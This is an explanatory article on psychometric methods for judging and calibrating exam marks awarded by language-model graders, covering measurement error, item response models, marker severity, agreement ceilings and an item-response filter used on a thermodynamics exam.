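# Psychometric calibration of uncertainty and decision thresholds in high-stakes automated assessment

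## Marks, measurement error and the three thresholds

Psychometric calibration of automated assessment is a set of statistical methods for deciding how far to trust marks awarded by software. Psychometrics is the science of measuring abilities and other mental traits through tests. Psychometricians have long studied how much a score would change if the same person sat the test again, and how well a person of a given ability should do on a given question. Researchers now apply both lines of research to exams marked by large language models, to decide which marks can stand, which a human should review, and who passes. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, call their version "psychometric calibration of uncertainty and decision thresholds".

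An engineering student sits a thermodynamics exam worth 65 points and needs 26 to pass. The student and the marks below are fictional, but the exam's total and pass mark come from an ETH Zurich exam on which Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024) tested automated marking in *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*. In one question, the student has to find the heat that flows from a reactor into its cooling jacket, and writes out a derivation by hand. One language model transcribes the scanned page, and another compares the transcript with the marking scheme one rubric item at a time. A rubric item is a single criterion that earns its own mark, and this question has four: the energy balance, two intermediate values and the final result.

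The automated marker (the software with its prompt and rubric) gives the energy balance 60% credit. The student may have got a sign wrong, or the transcription may have lost a minus sign, and nobody has read the page. Suppose the item is worth one point and the student's other marks add up to 25. The student passes with 26 if the energy balance counts and fails with 25 if it doesn't.

An exam like this is high-stakes, which the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body, defines as having important, direct consequences for the people, programmes or institutions involved. At ETH the consequences can include repeating a semester, and a third teaching assistant re-marks the exam when a student's average would otherwise be low enough to require this. Under *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published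 jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and two other professional bodies, the precision a score needs depends on its consequences. A decision that is hard to reverse calls for more precision than one that other evidence can confirm or correct.

### True score and the standard error of measurement

In classical test theory, a candidate's observed score (X) is the sum of a true score (T) and an error of measurement (E), so X = T + E. Traub and Rowley (1991), in *Understanding Reliability*, explain this with a thought experiment in which a student takes the same test a hundred times without learning from it or getting tired. The average of the scores is the student's true score. Their standard deviation is the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical gap, in points, between observed and true scores. In this invented example, the true score is 19.3 and the SEM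 is 1.4. Mood, guessing, luck in the choice of questions and marking mistakes all add to the variation in scores.

"True" is a slightly misleading word here, because only what varies from one testing to the next counts as measurement error. A student who is good at taking tests has a high true score even if everyone agrees that the test overstates their ability, because the advantage recurs on every retest. Similarly, if a wrong answer key lowers every candidate's score by a point, every true score drops by a point and the SEM doesn't change.

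No one can actually test a student a hundred times, so psychometricians estimate the error from a group. If errors are random and unrelated to true scores, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the true-score share of that total:

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

You can't tell from a single list of scores how much of the variance is error. Traub and Rowley point out that an observed variance of 100 could be 90 parts true score and 10 parts error, or 40 and 60. Separating the two takes at least two measurements of each person, which can come from two versions of the test, two sittings of the same test, or two halves of one test. Traub and Rowley give the scores of eighth-grade students who took two 30-question mathematics tests built to be equally difficult. Many students got similar scores on both,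 but one went from 27 to 16 and another from 5 to 16.

Rearranging the definition of reliability gives the formula for the SEM:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose scores on the thermodynamics exam have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.91. The observed variance is then 100, of which 91 is true-score variance and 9 is error variance. The SEM is the square root of 9, or 3 points.

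The SEM describes how observed scores spread around a known true score. If errors follow a bell curve, a candidate whose true score is 26 has about a 68% chance of an observed score between 23 and 29. Harvill (1991), in *Standard Error of Measurement*, warns against concluding that a student with an observed score of 26 has the same chance of a true score in that range. Estimating a true score from an observed one takes a regression whose slope equals the reliability, so the best estimate moves a little towards the group average. With an average of 36, the student's estimated true score is 36 + 0.91 × (26 − 36) = 26.9, and the typical error of that estimate is 10 × √(0.91 × 0.09), or about 2.9 points. The correction is small because the reliability is high, and it would be large on a less reliable test. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms*, from the American testing organisation ETS,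 adds that the true score can lie outside any such band and that the values inside it are not equally likely.

A single SEM is also an average over everyone who sat the exam. For items marked right or wrong, the error variance at a given true score is the sum of P(1 − P) over the items, where P is the chance that a candidate with that true score gets the item right. An item with P = 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, and an item with P = 0.9 adds 0.09. Error in raw points therefore tends to peak around the middle of the score range, and Harvill recommends a separate SEM for each score level. A pass mark at 40% of the points is close enough to that peak to be a concern.

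The SEM applies to a whole score, though. It gives the examiner a reason to doubt the student's 26, but it doesn't show that the energy balance is the mark to check. Identifying that mark requires a model of individual items.

### The two-parameter logistic model

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that predict success on an item from the candidate's ability and the item's own properties. The ETH researchers use the two-parameter logistic model (2PL), in which the probability of success is

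p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. Ability and difficulty share one scale, usually set so that the candidates' abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Harris (1989), in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, notes that values below −3 or above 3 are rare.

The graph of p against ability is an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a candidate has an even chance, so a harder item has its midpoint further to the right. The discrimination, a, sets how steep the curve is, and the slope at the midpoint is a/4. A high value of a separates candidates sharply, but only within a narrow range of ability around b. If a is negative, stronger candidates do worse than weaker ones, which usually points to a fault in the question or the rubric.

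Say the energy balance has a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, and the student has an ability of −0.3. Then a(θ − b) = 1.2 × (−0.8) = −0.96, and p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.96)) = 0.28. For a stronger candidate with an ability of 1.5, a(θ − b) = 1.2 and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)) = 0.77. Changing one parameter at a time moves both numbers:

| Item | Student, θ = −0.3 | Stronger candidate, θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.2, b = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
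| a = 2.4, b = 0.5 (sharper) | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| a = 1.2, b = 1.5 (harder) | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Discrimination values from Harris and the ETH studies can't be compared directly, because Harris, like many psychometricians, multiplies the discrimination, a, by 1.7 in the formula and the ETH studies don't. An item with a discrimination of 1.2 on the ETH scale has one of about 0.7 on Harris's, although its curve is the same.

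None of these parameters comes with the exam. All of them, abilities included, have to come out of the same table of marks. One common procedure alternates between candidates and items:

1. Build a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each rubric item, and enter 1 for credit and 0 for none. The automated marker awards percentages, so Kortemeyer and Nöhl treated 50% as the dividing line at this stage.
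2. Choose rough starting values for every ability, difficulty and discrimination.
3. Hold the items fixed. For each candidate, find the ability that makes that row of marks most probable. This is the θ at which the candidate's marks, each weighted by the item's discrimination, add up to the total the model expects.
4. Hold the abilities fixed. For each item, find the a and b that make that column most probable.
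5. Rescale the abilities to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, adjust the item parameters to match, and go back to step 3 until the numbers stop moving.

The rescaling is needed because the table alone doesn't determine the scale. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each θ − b, and therefore every p, unchanged. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the discriminations also changes nothing observable.

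Step 3 multiplies the probabilities of the separate marks to get the probability of a whole row. This is valid only under local independence, the assumption that once ability is known, success on one item does not change the probability of success on another. Because of the weighting in the same step, two candidates with equal scores can receive different ability estimates if one of them earned the points on more discriminating items.

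The entries needn't be 0 or 1. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit the 2PL to language models' answers rather than exam scripts, and their fitting criterion accepts any fraction from 0 to 1 provided the average response follows the curve. They also note that the alternating procedure may settle on a solution that isn't the best overall. Harris notes that the standard program of the 1980s could not produce an estimate for a candidate with a zero or perfect score, or for an item that everybody or nobody got right. Harris adds that guidance for the program asked for at least 40 items and at least 1,000 candidates, which few university courses have.

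Even with perfect parameters, p is only a probability. Harris's module includes a simulated data set in which the true abilities are known. On one item, under a version of the model that also allows for guessing, a candidate with an ability of −0.47 had a 39% chance of success and succeeded, while a candidate with an ability of 0.64 had a 64% chance and failed. The software had generated both answers from the model, so neither was a marking error. A mark that departs from p may be wrong, or the candidate may have done something unlikely.

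### Two meanings of "calibration"

Psychometricians working with IRT use "calibration" to mean item calibration, which is estimating an item's parameters, as in the five steps above. Machine-learning researchers use it to mean probability calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, call an automated marker's confidence calibrated when a stated confidence of 0.8 goes with 80% accuracy. If a calibrated marker attaches 90% confidence to 200 marks, about 180 should agree with the reference marks, which are the human marks used as the standard.

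Item calibration and probability calibration need different evidence. Item calibration uses only the table of marks, and the ETH procedure completes it before anyone consults a human mark. Checking probability calibration requires reference marks, because it depends on how often the software was right. Success at one is also little evidence of success at the other. An examiner could know the difficulty of the energy balance to two decimal places and have no idea whether the 60% is correct. The student's p of 0.28 is the model's expected credit for a candidate of that ability, not a 28% confidence in the mark.

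Looser uses of "calibration" add to the confusion. In NCME's glossary, it can mean relating the scores of two tests that differ in reliability, or training human scorers until they agree. Kortemeyer and colleagues write that they "calibrated" a filter for doubtful marks, meaning that they tuned its settings. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues likewise write of "threshold calibration". Choosing a cut-off is a decision about acceptable risk, and it can follow good or bad calibration of either kind.

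### Credit threshold, acceptance threshold, pass mark

Three separate cut-offs stand between the 60% on the energy balance and the student's result.

The credit threshold is the level of partial credit above which an automated mark counts as correct. At ETH, the prompt asked the language model for a percentage, but the thermodynamics teaching assistants nearly always gave an item full credit or none, so the threshold converts the percentage to one or the other. The student's 60% becomes a full point with a threshold of 0.5 and zero with a threshold of 0.7. Kortemeyer and Nöhl call this the correctness threshold, while Kortemeyer and colleagues call it the partial-credit threshold. Kortemeyer and colleagues also send every mark below it to a human, so the software can award credit but can't refuse it unsupervised. Kortemeyer and Nöhl treat that safeguard as optional.

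The acceptance threshold is the level of uncertainty above which an automated mark goes to a human. The ETH studies measure uncertainty as the absolute difference between the automated mark and the expected mark under the 2PL. For the energy balance, that is |0.60 − 0.28| = 0.32. The mark stands if the acceptance threshold is 0.4, but the page goes to a teaching assistant if it is 0.2. The ETH papers call the acceptance threshold the "uncertainty threshold" or the "risk threshold". When the measure is the marker's own confidence, higher values mean less uncertainty, so accepting only marks with at least 90% confidence amounts to an acceptance threshold of 10% uncertainty.

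Coverage is the share of marking decisions that the examiner accepts from the automated marker without human review; Kortemeyer and Nöhl call it the acceptance rate. An exam with 250 candidates and 60 rubric items involves 15,000 decisions. If 12,000 of them clear the acceptance threshold, coverage is 80% and humans award the other 3,000 marks, an average of 12 per candidate. High coverage therefore doesn't mean that most scripts need no human marking. It also doesn't measure how many of the accepted marks are right. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues account for accuracy by reporting coverage at a fixed risk, which is the largest share of marks that software could handle while accuracy stays above a chosen target.

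The pass mark is the score that separates passing from failing. It applies to the candidate's total, regardless of how each mark was awarded. NCME and ETS use the broader term "cut score", which also covers other grade boundaries. The ETH course staff set the pass mark at 26 after adjusting it slightly to match gaps in the distribution of points. Because every score contains some error, some candidates will pass or fail wrongly wherever the pass mark is set.

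With a credit threshold of 0.5 and an acceptance threshold of 0.4, the fictional student gets the point for the energy balance, scores 26 and passes without anyone reading the derivation. Raising the credit threshold to 0.7 makes the student fail, again without anyone reading it. Lowering the acceptance threshold to 0.2 means that a teaching assistant reads the page and decides whether the balance deserves the point, so the credit threshold no longer affects this mark. With a pass mark of 25, the student would pass in all three cases, whether or not the energy balance was right.

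## How the automated marker adds error to a score

The SEM combines marking errors with every other source of variation in a score, so it doesn't show how much of the error comes from the marker or whether marking the script again would help. Some of an automated marker's errors change with every run, but others recur each time, so marking the script again doesn't reduce them.

### Four parts of the marker's error

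The gap between an automated score and the score a panel of careful examiners would settle on has four parts. The first is variation between runs. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same script might get 24 points on one run and 27 on the next. The second is constant severity or leniency, a tendency to give every script too little or too much credit. The third is severity that depends on the item or the kind of response, as when a marker is strict about derivations and lenient about final results. The fourth is misclassification, a wrong decision about one rubric item on one script, with no wider pattern. If the transcript is missing a minus sign from the student's energy balance, every run that uses it may repeat the same mistake.

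The table gives an invented size for each part of the error, as a mean squared error in points. The parts add up to the total if they are unrelated. Averaging ten independent runs divides the variation between runs by ten and doesn't change the other parts.

| Part of the error | One run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Constant severity (1.5 points too low) | 2.25 | 2.25 |
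| Severity that depends on item or response | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Misclassification | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Total | 9.38 | 5.78 |
| Typical error (square root of total) | 3.1 points | 2.4 points |

Unlimited runs would only reduce the typical error to 2.3 points. The ten-run average looks much more precise than it is, because it would move by only about 0.6 points (the square root of 0.40) if the examiner repeated the whole exercise, a quarter of its typical error. Consistency between runs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Constant severity, like a wrong answer key, doesn't show up in an ordinary SEM either.

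Repeated marks on one response also violate an IRT model's assumption of local independence, because they all depend on the same piece of work (Song, LeBeau and Lee, 2021, *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation*). An analyst who enters them as if they came from different questions may still get unbiased ability estimates, but the standard errors will be too small. Entering ten runs as ten items, for example, would make the model treat the exam as longer than it is.

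A second marker with different habits can reduce error more than a second run of the same software, because both runs share any tendency it has to mark harshly or leniently. Two people may err in opposite directions. In simulated tests of five or ten questions, Song and colleagues found that double marking reduced the effects of marker bias and inconsistency, compared with single marking.

### Sensitivity and specificity

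On a right-or-wrong rubric item, two rates describe the marker's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of deserving responses that get credit from the marker. Specificity is the share of undeserving responses that get none. If a share s of the candidates deserve the point, the success rate in the automated marks is

observed rate = s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × (1 − specificity)

If 40% of candidates deserve the point, a marker with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 credits 48% of them, 36% correctly and 12% wrongly. If 80% deserve it, the marker credits 76%. If two-thirds deserve it, the false positives and false negatives cancel, so the observed rate is correct even though 13% of the marks are wrong. An examiner who compares only the human and automated success rates would not detect these errors.

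Yang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference for Error-Prone Count Data*, work out what these rates do to a total. For a candidate who deserves T points on N one-point items, the average automated score is

T × sensitivity + (N − T) × (1 − specificity)

On a 60-item exam, the marker above gives an average of 28.8 points to a candidate who deserves 24, and 47 to one who deserves 50. On average, it multiplies the true difference between any two candidates by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.7. Adding a constant to every score can't correct this, because weak candidates gain points while strong ones lose them. If the errors are independent, individual scores also vary around these averages, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points for the candidate who deserves 24.

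Yang and colleagues estimated both rates for children reading aloud. Each child read one of ten passages of 44 to 69 words, and several raters agreed on how many words the child had read correctly. A single human rater matched that count exactly for 64% of the children, and a speech-recognition system did so for 42%. The human was off by more than one word for 9% of the children and the software for 25%. One pair of rates fitted the human's counts well across all ten passages, but the software needed a separate pair for each passage. Its specificity, estimated by one method, ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

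Those specificity estimates are imprecise because the children misread few words, so the software had few chances to accept a misread one. Across all passages, the same data gave an estimate of 0.66 by maximum likelihood and 0.91 by least squares. An examiner has the same problem with an easy rubric item, since there may be hundreds of responses that deserve credit for estimating sensitivity, but only a handful that don't for estimating specificity.

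### What misclassification does to an item's curve

Misclassification also distorts the item parameters if an analyst fits the 2PL to automated marks as though they were human ones. Bengs, Brefeld and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores*, derive the curve that the automated marks follow when the human marks follow a 2PL. With p for the 2PL probability of a human credit, FP for the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) and FN for the false-negative rate (1 − sensitivity), the probability of an automated credit is

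FP + (1 − FN − FP) × p

With the rates above, the curve starts at 0.2 instead of 0, because even the weakest candidates get some undeserved credit, and levels off at 0.9 instead of 1. Psychometricians call this a four-parameter logistic (4PL) model.

If the energy balance item's discrimination of 1.2 and difficulty of 0.5 describe the human marks, the student with a 28% chance of deserving the point has a 39% chance of getting it from the software, and the stronger candidate's chance falls from 77% to 74%. A 2PL curve through the 39% and 74% figures has a discrimination of 0.81 and a difficulty of 0.23, so the marker's error makes the item look easier and worse at telling candidates apart than it is. The ETH check compares each mark with an expected mark from this kind of fit, so the expected mark already contains some of the marker's error.

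### Joint models of manual and automatic marks

Bengs and colleagues turn the derivation into a way of correcting ability estimates. Their joint model has two components, an IRT model for the manual mark and a classification-error model for the automatic mark given the manual one. Multiplying the two gives the probability of any pair of marks. Summing over the possible manual marks then leaves a model that needs only the automatic mark. In practice, the analyst proceeds in three steps:

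1. Fit the 2PL to human marks to get each item's difficulty and discrimination.
2. Run the software on the same responses and count its false positives and false negatives, item by item.
3. Put both sets of numbers into the 4PL formula and use it to estimate the abilities of new candidates from automatic marks alone.

The simpler version of the model gives each item constant error rates. The other version lets the rates change with ability, which is plausible because a strong candidate's wrong answer may look more like a right one. Varying rates take more data to estimate, and Bengs and colleagues' simulations suggest that at least 1,000 people are needed.

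When false positives outnumbered false negatives in the simulations, applying the human-mark model, which ignores marking errors, to automatic marks overestimated ability by about 0.3 logits. A logit is a unit of log-odds. On an item with a discrimination of 1, an extra 0.3 logits of ability raises the chance of success from 50% to 57%. The bias practically disappeared when the two error rates were balanced. On short tests, the uncorrected estimates had a smaller typical error than the corrected ones, despite being biased.

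Bengs and colleagues then tried the models on eight reading questions from the German part of PISA 2012, an international survey of 15-year-olds' skills. Each question had more than 4,000 responses. Two programs marked the responses, an older one that groups answers by meaning, and one that uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The table shows how closely ability estimates from automatic marks correlated with those from human marks.

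| Test-takers and program | Errors ignored | Constant error rates | Rates vary with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, older program | 0.820 | 0.806 | 0.808 |
| All, transformer | 0.848 | 0.852 | 0.849 |
| At least one wrong mark, older program | 0.295 | 0.385 | 0.365 |
| At least one wrong mark, transformer | 0.235 | 0.421 | 0.377 |

Across all test-takers, the correction made almost no difference, because about three-quarters of them had no marking errors. It helped the others, but an examiner can't tell in advance who they are. The results on bias were also mixed. The older program made more false positives than false negatives and overestimated ability by 0.18 logits. Correcting with constant error rates turned this into an underestimate of 0.12 logits, and using rates that varied with ability made the underestimate larger, at 0.28, even though the false-positive rate varied with ability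 on seven of the eight questions.

Eight questions are too few for a firm conclusion, since even the estimates from human marks had a reliability of only 0.58. The case for the joint model is strongest on a longer exam with unequal error rates. The model can also be used to calculate how much imperfect marking raises the SEM, and Bengs and colleagues suggest using that increase to decide which items to send to human markers. Their framework treats every human mark as correct, so it counts any disagreement as an error by the software.

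### Many-facet Rasch models

A joint model describes one automated marker against human marks. With several markers, human or automated, psychometricians often use a many-facet Rasch model, which gives each marker a severity on the same scale as ability and difficulty. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard form:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that a marker awards k points, and P_(k−1) is the probability of one point fewer. Ability is θ, the item's difficulty is δ and the marker's severity is λ, while τ_k allows some steps up the mark scale to be harder than others. Unlike the 2PL, the model has no separate discrimination parameter for each item. On a one-point item with δ = 0.5 and τ = 0, a candidate with θ = −0.3 has a 31% chance of credit from a marker of average severity (λ = 0) and a 21% chance from a marker with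 λ = 0.5.

Estimating a marker's severity requires a record of who awarded each mark and some overlap in the scripts that markers assess. If one teaching assistant marks all of group A and another marks all of group B, no model can separate an assistant's strictness from a group's weakness. Software makes the overlap easy to arrange because it can mark every script. Severity may also drift, so an estimate may become outdated.

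The additive form makes the strong assumption that a marker is equally severe on every item. In the tradition that *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes, analysts treat poor fit as information about the markers, the items or the ability that the test is supposed to measure, rather than patching the model.

*Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference paper on scoring student writing, found that a language model was about as severe overall as a human expert, but more lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions. These tendencies can cancel out in a student's total even when the marks for ideas and language are both wrong, so a single measure of severity can hide them. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) found that, across two tasks, a language model was the most lenient marker, an older machine-learning scorer was the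 strictest, and human raters fell in between. On one task, though, the humans' severity varied more between scenarios than the software's did, so human severity can also depend on the item. Neither study supports a general rule that language models are lenient.

When several people or programs mark the same response, the hierarchical rater model avoids the false precision that Song and colleagues warn about. It places an "ideal rating" η between the candidate's ability and the marks. An IRT model links ability to the ideal rating, and each marker then reports that rating with some bias φ and some inconsistency ψ:

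P(mark = k) is proportional to exp(−(k − η − φ)² / 2ψ²)

When a response deserves 1 point out of 2, a marker with φ = −0.4 and ψ = 0.5 awards 0 points 39% of the time, 1 point 59% of the time and 2 points 2% of the time. More marks for that response make the estimate of its η more precise, but they can't add evidence about how the candidate would do on other questions. Song and colleagues found in simulations that this model estimated ability more accurately than a standard IRT model, but they had generated the biased marks from the hierarchical model itself, which gave it an advantage.

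### One offset for each AI judge

The largest of these tests of severity correction involves AI systems on both sides. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, present a benchmark of 820 problems from Meta, most of them with a rubric of separately marked criteria. Five language models acted as judges and scored the answers of 53 "candidates", which were mostly AI models at various settings. After converting each score to logits (y), Patel and colleagues fitted

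y = a(θ − b) + γ + error

where a, b and θ have their usual 2PL meanings and γ is the judge's offset. A positive offset means leniency, the reverse of the sign in the Rasch model, and the five offsets add up to zero. They ranged from +0.56 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.54 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

To test the correction, Patel and colleagues estimated every candidate's ability from each judge's scores alone and compared the result with the estimate from all five judges. Without the offsets, Gemini 3 Flash overestimated ability by 0.36 logits on average and Claude 4.5 Haiku underestimated it by 0.35. The candidates' abilities spanned a little over 3 logits, so a change of judge could be mistaken for a real difference in ability. Subtracting the offsets reduced these biases to 0.04 and 0.05. After the correction, no candidate moved more than three places in the ranking, whichever of the five judges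 was used.

Constant severity is easy to remove once someone has measured it. Measuring it requires a set of answers that all the judges have scored, so a new judge has to score those answers before anyone can correct its marks. For an exam, a new model version or a rewritten prompt should arguably count as a new judge.

The offsets are also relative: they add up to zero, so they show only how each judge compares with the panel's average. Five lenient judges would produce the same offsets as five fair ones. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that all their scorers are language models, with no human marks as an anchor. An examiner applying a fixed pass mark needs that anchor. An offset also does little to correct a single mark, because it adjusts an average over hundreds of problems and can't show whether the judge misread the energy balance.

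### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory extends the idea of reliability by dividing the variance of scores among its sources, such as candidates, tasks and markers, and the interactions between them. The analyst can then predict how dependable scores would be with more tasks or more markers. The index of dependability, Φ, is

Φ = variance between candidates / (variance between candidates + error variance)

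The formula for Φ divides the variance from each source of error by the number of tasks, markers or task-marker combinations that the final score averages over. Unlike the usual reliability coefficient, Φ counts differences in severity between markers as error, so it suits decisions against a fixed pass mark. The analysis needs repeated measurement, ideally with every marker scoring every candidate on every task, but it doesn't need human marks.

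Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, applies the theory to 24 automated essay markers. They combined six text encoders, which turn an essay into numbers, with four methods of turning those numbers into a score. All 24 had learned from the same examiners' marks, and each scored two English essays by 300 candidates on a scale from 0 to 15. Combining some of Gui's components gives this breakdown:

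| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 31.1% |
| Candidate × task | 9.6% |
| Candidate × marker | 12.1% |
| Candidate × task × marker, including leftover error | 45.7% |
| Constant differences between markers | 0.4% |
| Other | 1.0% |

The markers hardly differed in overall severity. They disagreed about particular candidates and especially about particular essays, so a fixed adjustment to each marker's scores would have removed almost none of the disagreement. The contrast with Patel and colleagues' judges probably comes from the training, since fitting every marker to the same human marks brings their averages closer together. Gui fixed the random seed and included each marker only once, so the design can't show variation between runs.

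Φ was 0.76 with both essays and all 24 markers, but only 0.43 for one marker chosen from the 24. With one marker, the variance between candidates is 1.158 and the error variance is 1.521, so Φ = 1.158 / 2.679. Averaging over 24 markers reduces the error variance to 0.36. Half of that is the interaction between candidate and task, which only more essays would reduce.

Gui's main addition is to calculate dependability separately for three groups of essays, sorted by the entropy of their wording, a measure of how varied and unpredictable the vocabulary is. Within single essays, Φ was 0.88 in the group with the most predictable wording, 0.87 in the middle group and 0.84 in the least predictable. Reaching 0.80 took 12 markers in the first two groups and 16 in the last. The average gap between automated and human marks was almost the same in all three, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have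 shown the difference in dependability. That difference was small, however, and with groups of equal size its 95% confidence interval just included zero.

Changing the exam had a far larger effect. Gui retrained the markers and tested them on essays by 78 candidates from the following year's papers. The markers ranked candidates about as dependably as before, but Φ fell from 0.76 to 0.53. Their scores had shifted by an average of 1.64 points out of 15, and the size of the shift varied by scoring method. Marker severity, which had been negligible on the first year's exam, was now a serious source of error.

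### How imperfect human marks cap agreement

Researchers usually judge an automated marker by how well it agrees with human marks, which contain errors of their own. The usual statistic is kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a human and a program each credit 70% of responses, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.64. In Bengs and colleagues' study, kappa between the programs' marks and human marks ranged from 0.59 to 0.97, depending on the question.

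For marks on a longer scale, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the average squared gap expected by chance. QWK also falls when one marker is more severe than the other. If two sets of marks correlate at 0.9 and both have a standard deviation of 2, a one-point difference in their averages lowers QWK to about 0.80.

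Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses classical test theory to derive the highest QWK that a marker can reach against imperfect human marks. Suppose that two people mark each essay, that each mark is the true score plus an independent error, and that the reference mark is the average of the two. Averaging halves the error variance, so the reliabilities of one human mark (ρ₁) and of the average (ρ₂) are

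ρ₁ = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E)) and ρ₂ = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E)/2)

A perfect marker would report T itself, which has a correlation of √ρ₂ with the reference mark. QWK is close to the correlation when both sets of marks have the same average and spread, so a perfect marker can reach a QWK of at most about √ρ₂. By the same reasoning, a marker with as much error as one human can reach about √(ρ₁ρ₂).

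With a true-score variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, ρ₁ is 0.80 and ρ₂ is 0.89. A perfect marker would then score 0.94 against the average of two human marks and a human-like one 0.84, while two humans would agree with each other at no more than 0.80. Many studies use agreement between humans as the upper limit for software. But that agreement is between two noisy marks, while the software is compared with a less noisy average, so a program can exceed the limit without being better than a human marker.

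Uto estimated the ceilings for two public collections of essays. ASAP has essays on eight prompts, and ELLIPSE has essays by English learners with separate marks for six traits. The table gives averages over prompts for ASAP and over traits for ELLIPSE. BERT is a standard language model from 2018 that Uto trained on the marked essays. The last column gives published results for stronger systems, which were tested under slightly different conditions.

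| QWK | Perfect marker | Human-like marker | Two humans | BERT | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

A QWK of 0.69 on ELLIPSE is well above the human-like level for that dataset, while a QWK of 0.82 on ASAP is only just above the level there. A fixed standard such as "QWK above 0.7" would therefore reject the ELLIPSE marker and accept the ASAP one, even though the ELLIPSE marker compares better with a human.

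The derivation assumes that human markers' errors are independent. If markers share a bias, such as favoring long essays, averaging doesn't remove it, and Uto warns that the real ceiling for a perfect marker may be lower than the estimate. Software trained on those marks can learn the same bias, which raises its agreement with the markers but not its accuracy. Estimating either ceiling also requires at least two human marks per response. Staff on a course where one teaching assistant marks each problem would first have to double-mark a sample, and so would anyone testing software on proofs, where experts also disagree.

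## Checking each mark against an item response model

Double-marking takes staff time, and the corrections for misclassification and severity also need extra marks, from people or from other software. Kortemeyer and Nöhl look for doubtful marks without collecting extra ones. Their filter refers a mark to a teaching assistant when it differs too much from the mark expected under the 2PL model.

### The filter step by step

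On the thermodynamics exam, the procedure was roughly this:

1. Transcribe the script. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, turned each scanned page into text and equations and described any diagrams in German prose.
2. Mark every rubric item ten times. GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, marked one part of a problem at a time. The average of its ten percentages, written as a fraction, is the automated mark, s.
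3. Set aside any part of a problem where all of a candidate's marks are zero, on the assumption that the candidate skipped it.
4. Fit the 2PL to the remaining automated marks.
5. Calculate the expected mark, p, for each candidate on each item, and the item-response discrepancy, u = |p − s|.
6. Accept the mark if u is below the acceptance threshold, U. If rule P is on, s must also be above the credit threshold, C. All other marks go to a human.
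7. Turn each accepted mark into full credit if s is above C, and into no credit otherwise.

Under Rule P, only a person can refuse credit. Kortemeyer and colleagues made this safeguard compulsory on their calculus exam. Kortemeyer and Nöhl consulted human marks only after these steps, to see how well the filter had worked.

This example uses a fictional student with an ability of −0.3, and the parameters and marks in the table are also invented. The credit threshold is 0.5 and the acceptance threshold is 0.4. The two intermediate values in the reactor question are the enthalpies (heat contents) of the liquid flowing in and out.

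| Rubric item | a | b | Expected mark p | Automated mark s | Discrepancy u | Rule P off | Rule P on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy balance | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.32 | Credit | Credit |
| Inlet enthalpy | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.18 | Credit | Credit |
| Outlet enthalpy | 1.0 | −1.3 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.53 | Human | Human |
| Final result | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 | No credit | Human |

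Most candidates of this ability can look up the outlet enthalpy correctly, so a mark of 0.20 is surprising and a teaching assistant checks the page. The transcription may have garbled a digit. The 2PL model predicts a low mark on the final result, so the refusal stands unless rule P is on.

The 0.60 on the energy balance could come from ten runs that all gave 60%, or from six that gave full credit and four that gave none. The filter treats both cases the same because only the average enters u.

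### Results on the thermodynamics exam

The ETH group had first tried to use that variation between runs. In *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024) had an older model, GPT-4-32k, mark the same exam ten times. They fitted a straight line relating the average automated totals to the human ones, and it accounted for 46% of the variation in the automated totals (R² = 0.46). They then removed the scripts whose marks varied most between runs, along with totals below one point, which left 84% of the scripts but raised R² only to 0.49.

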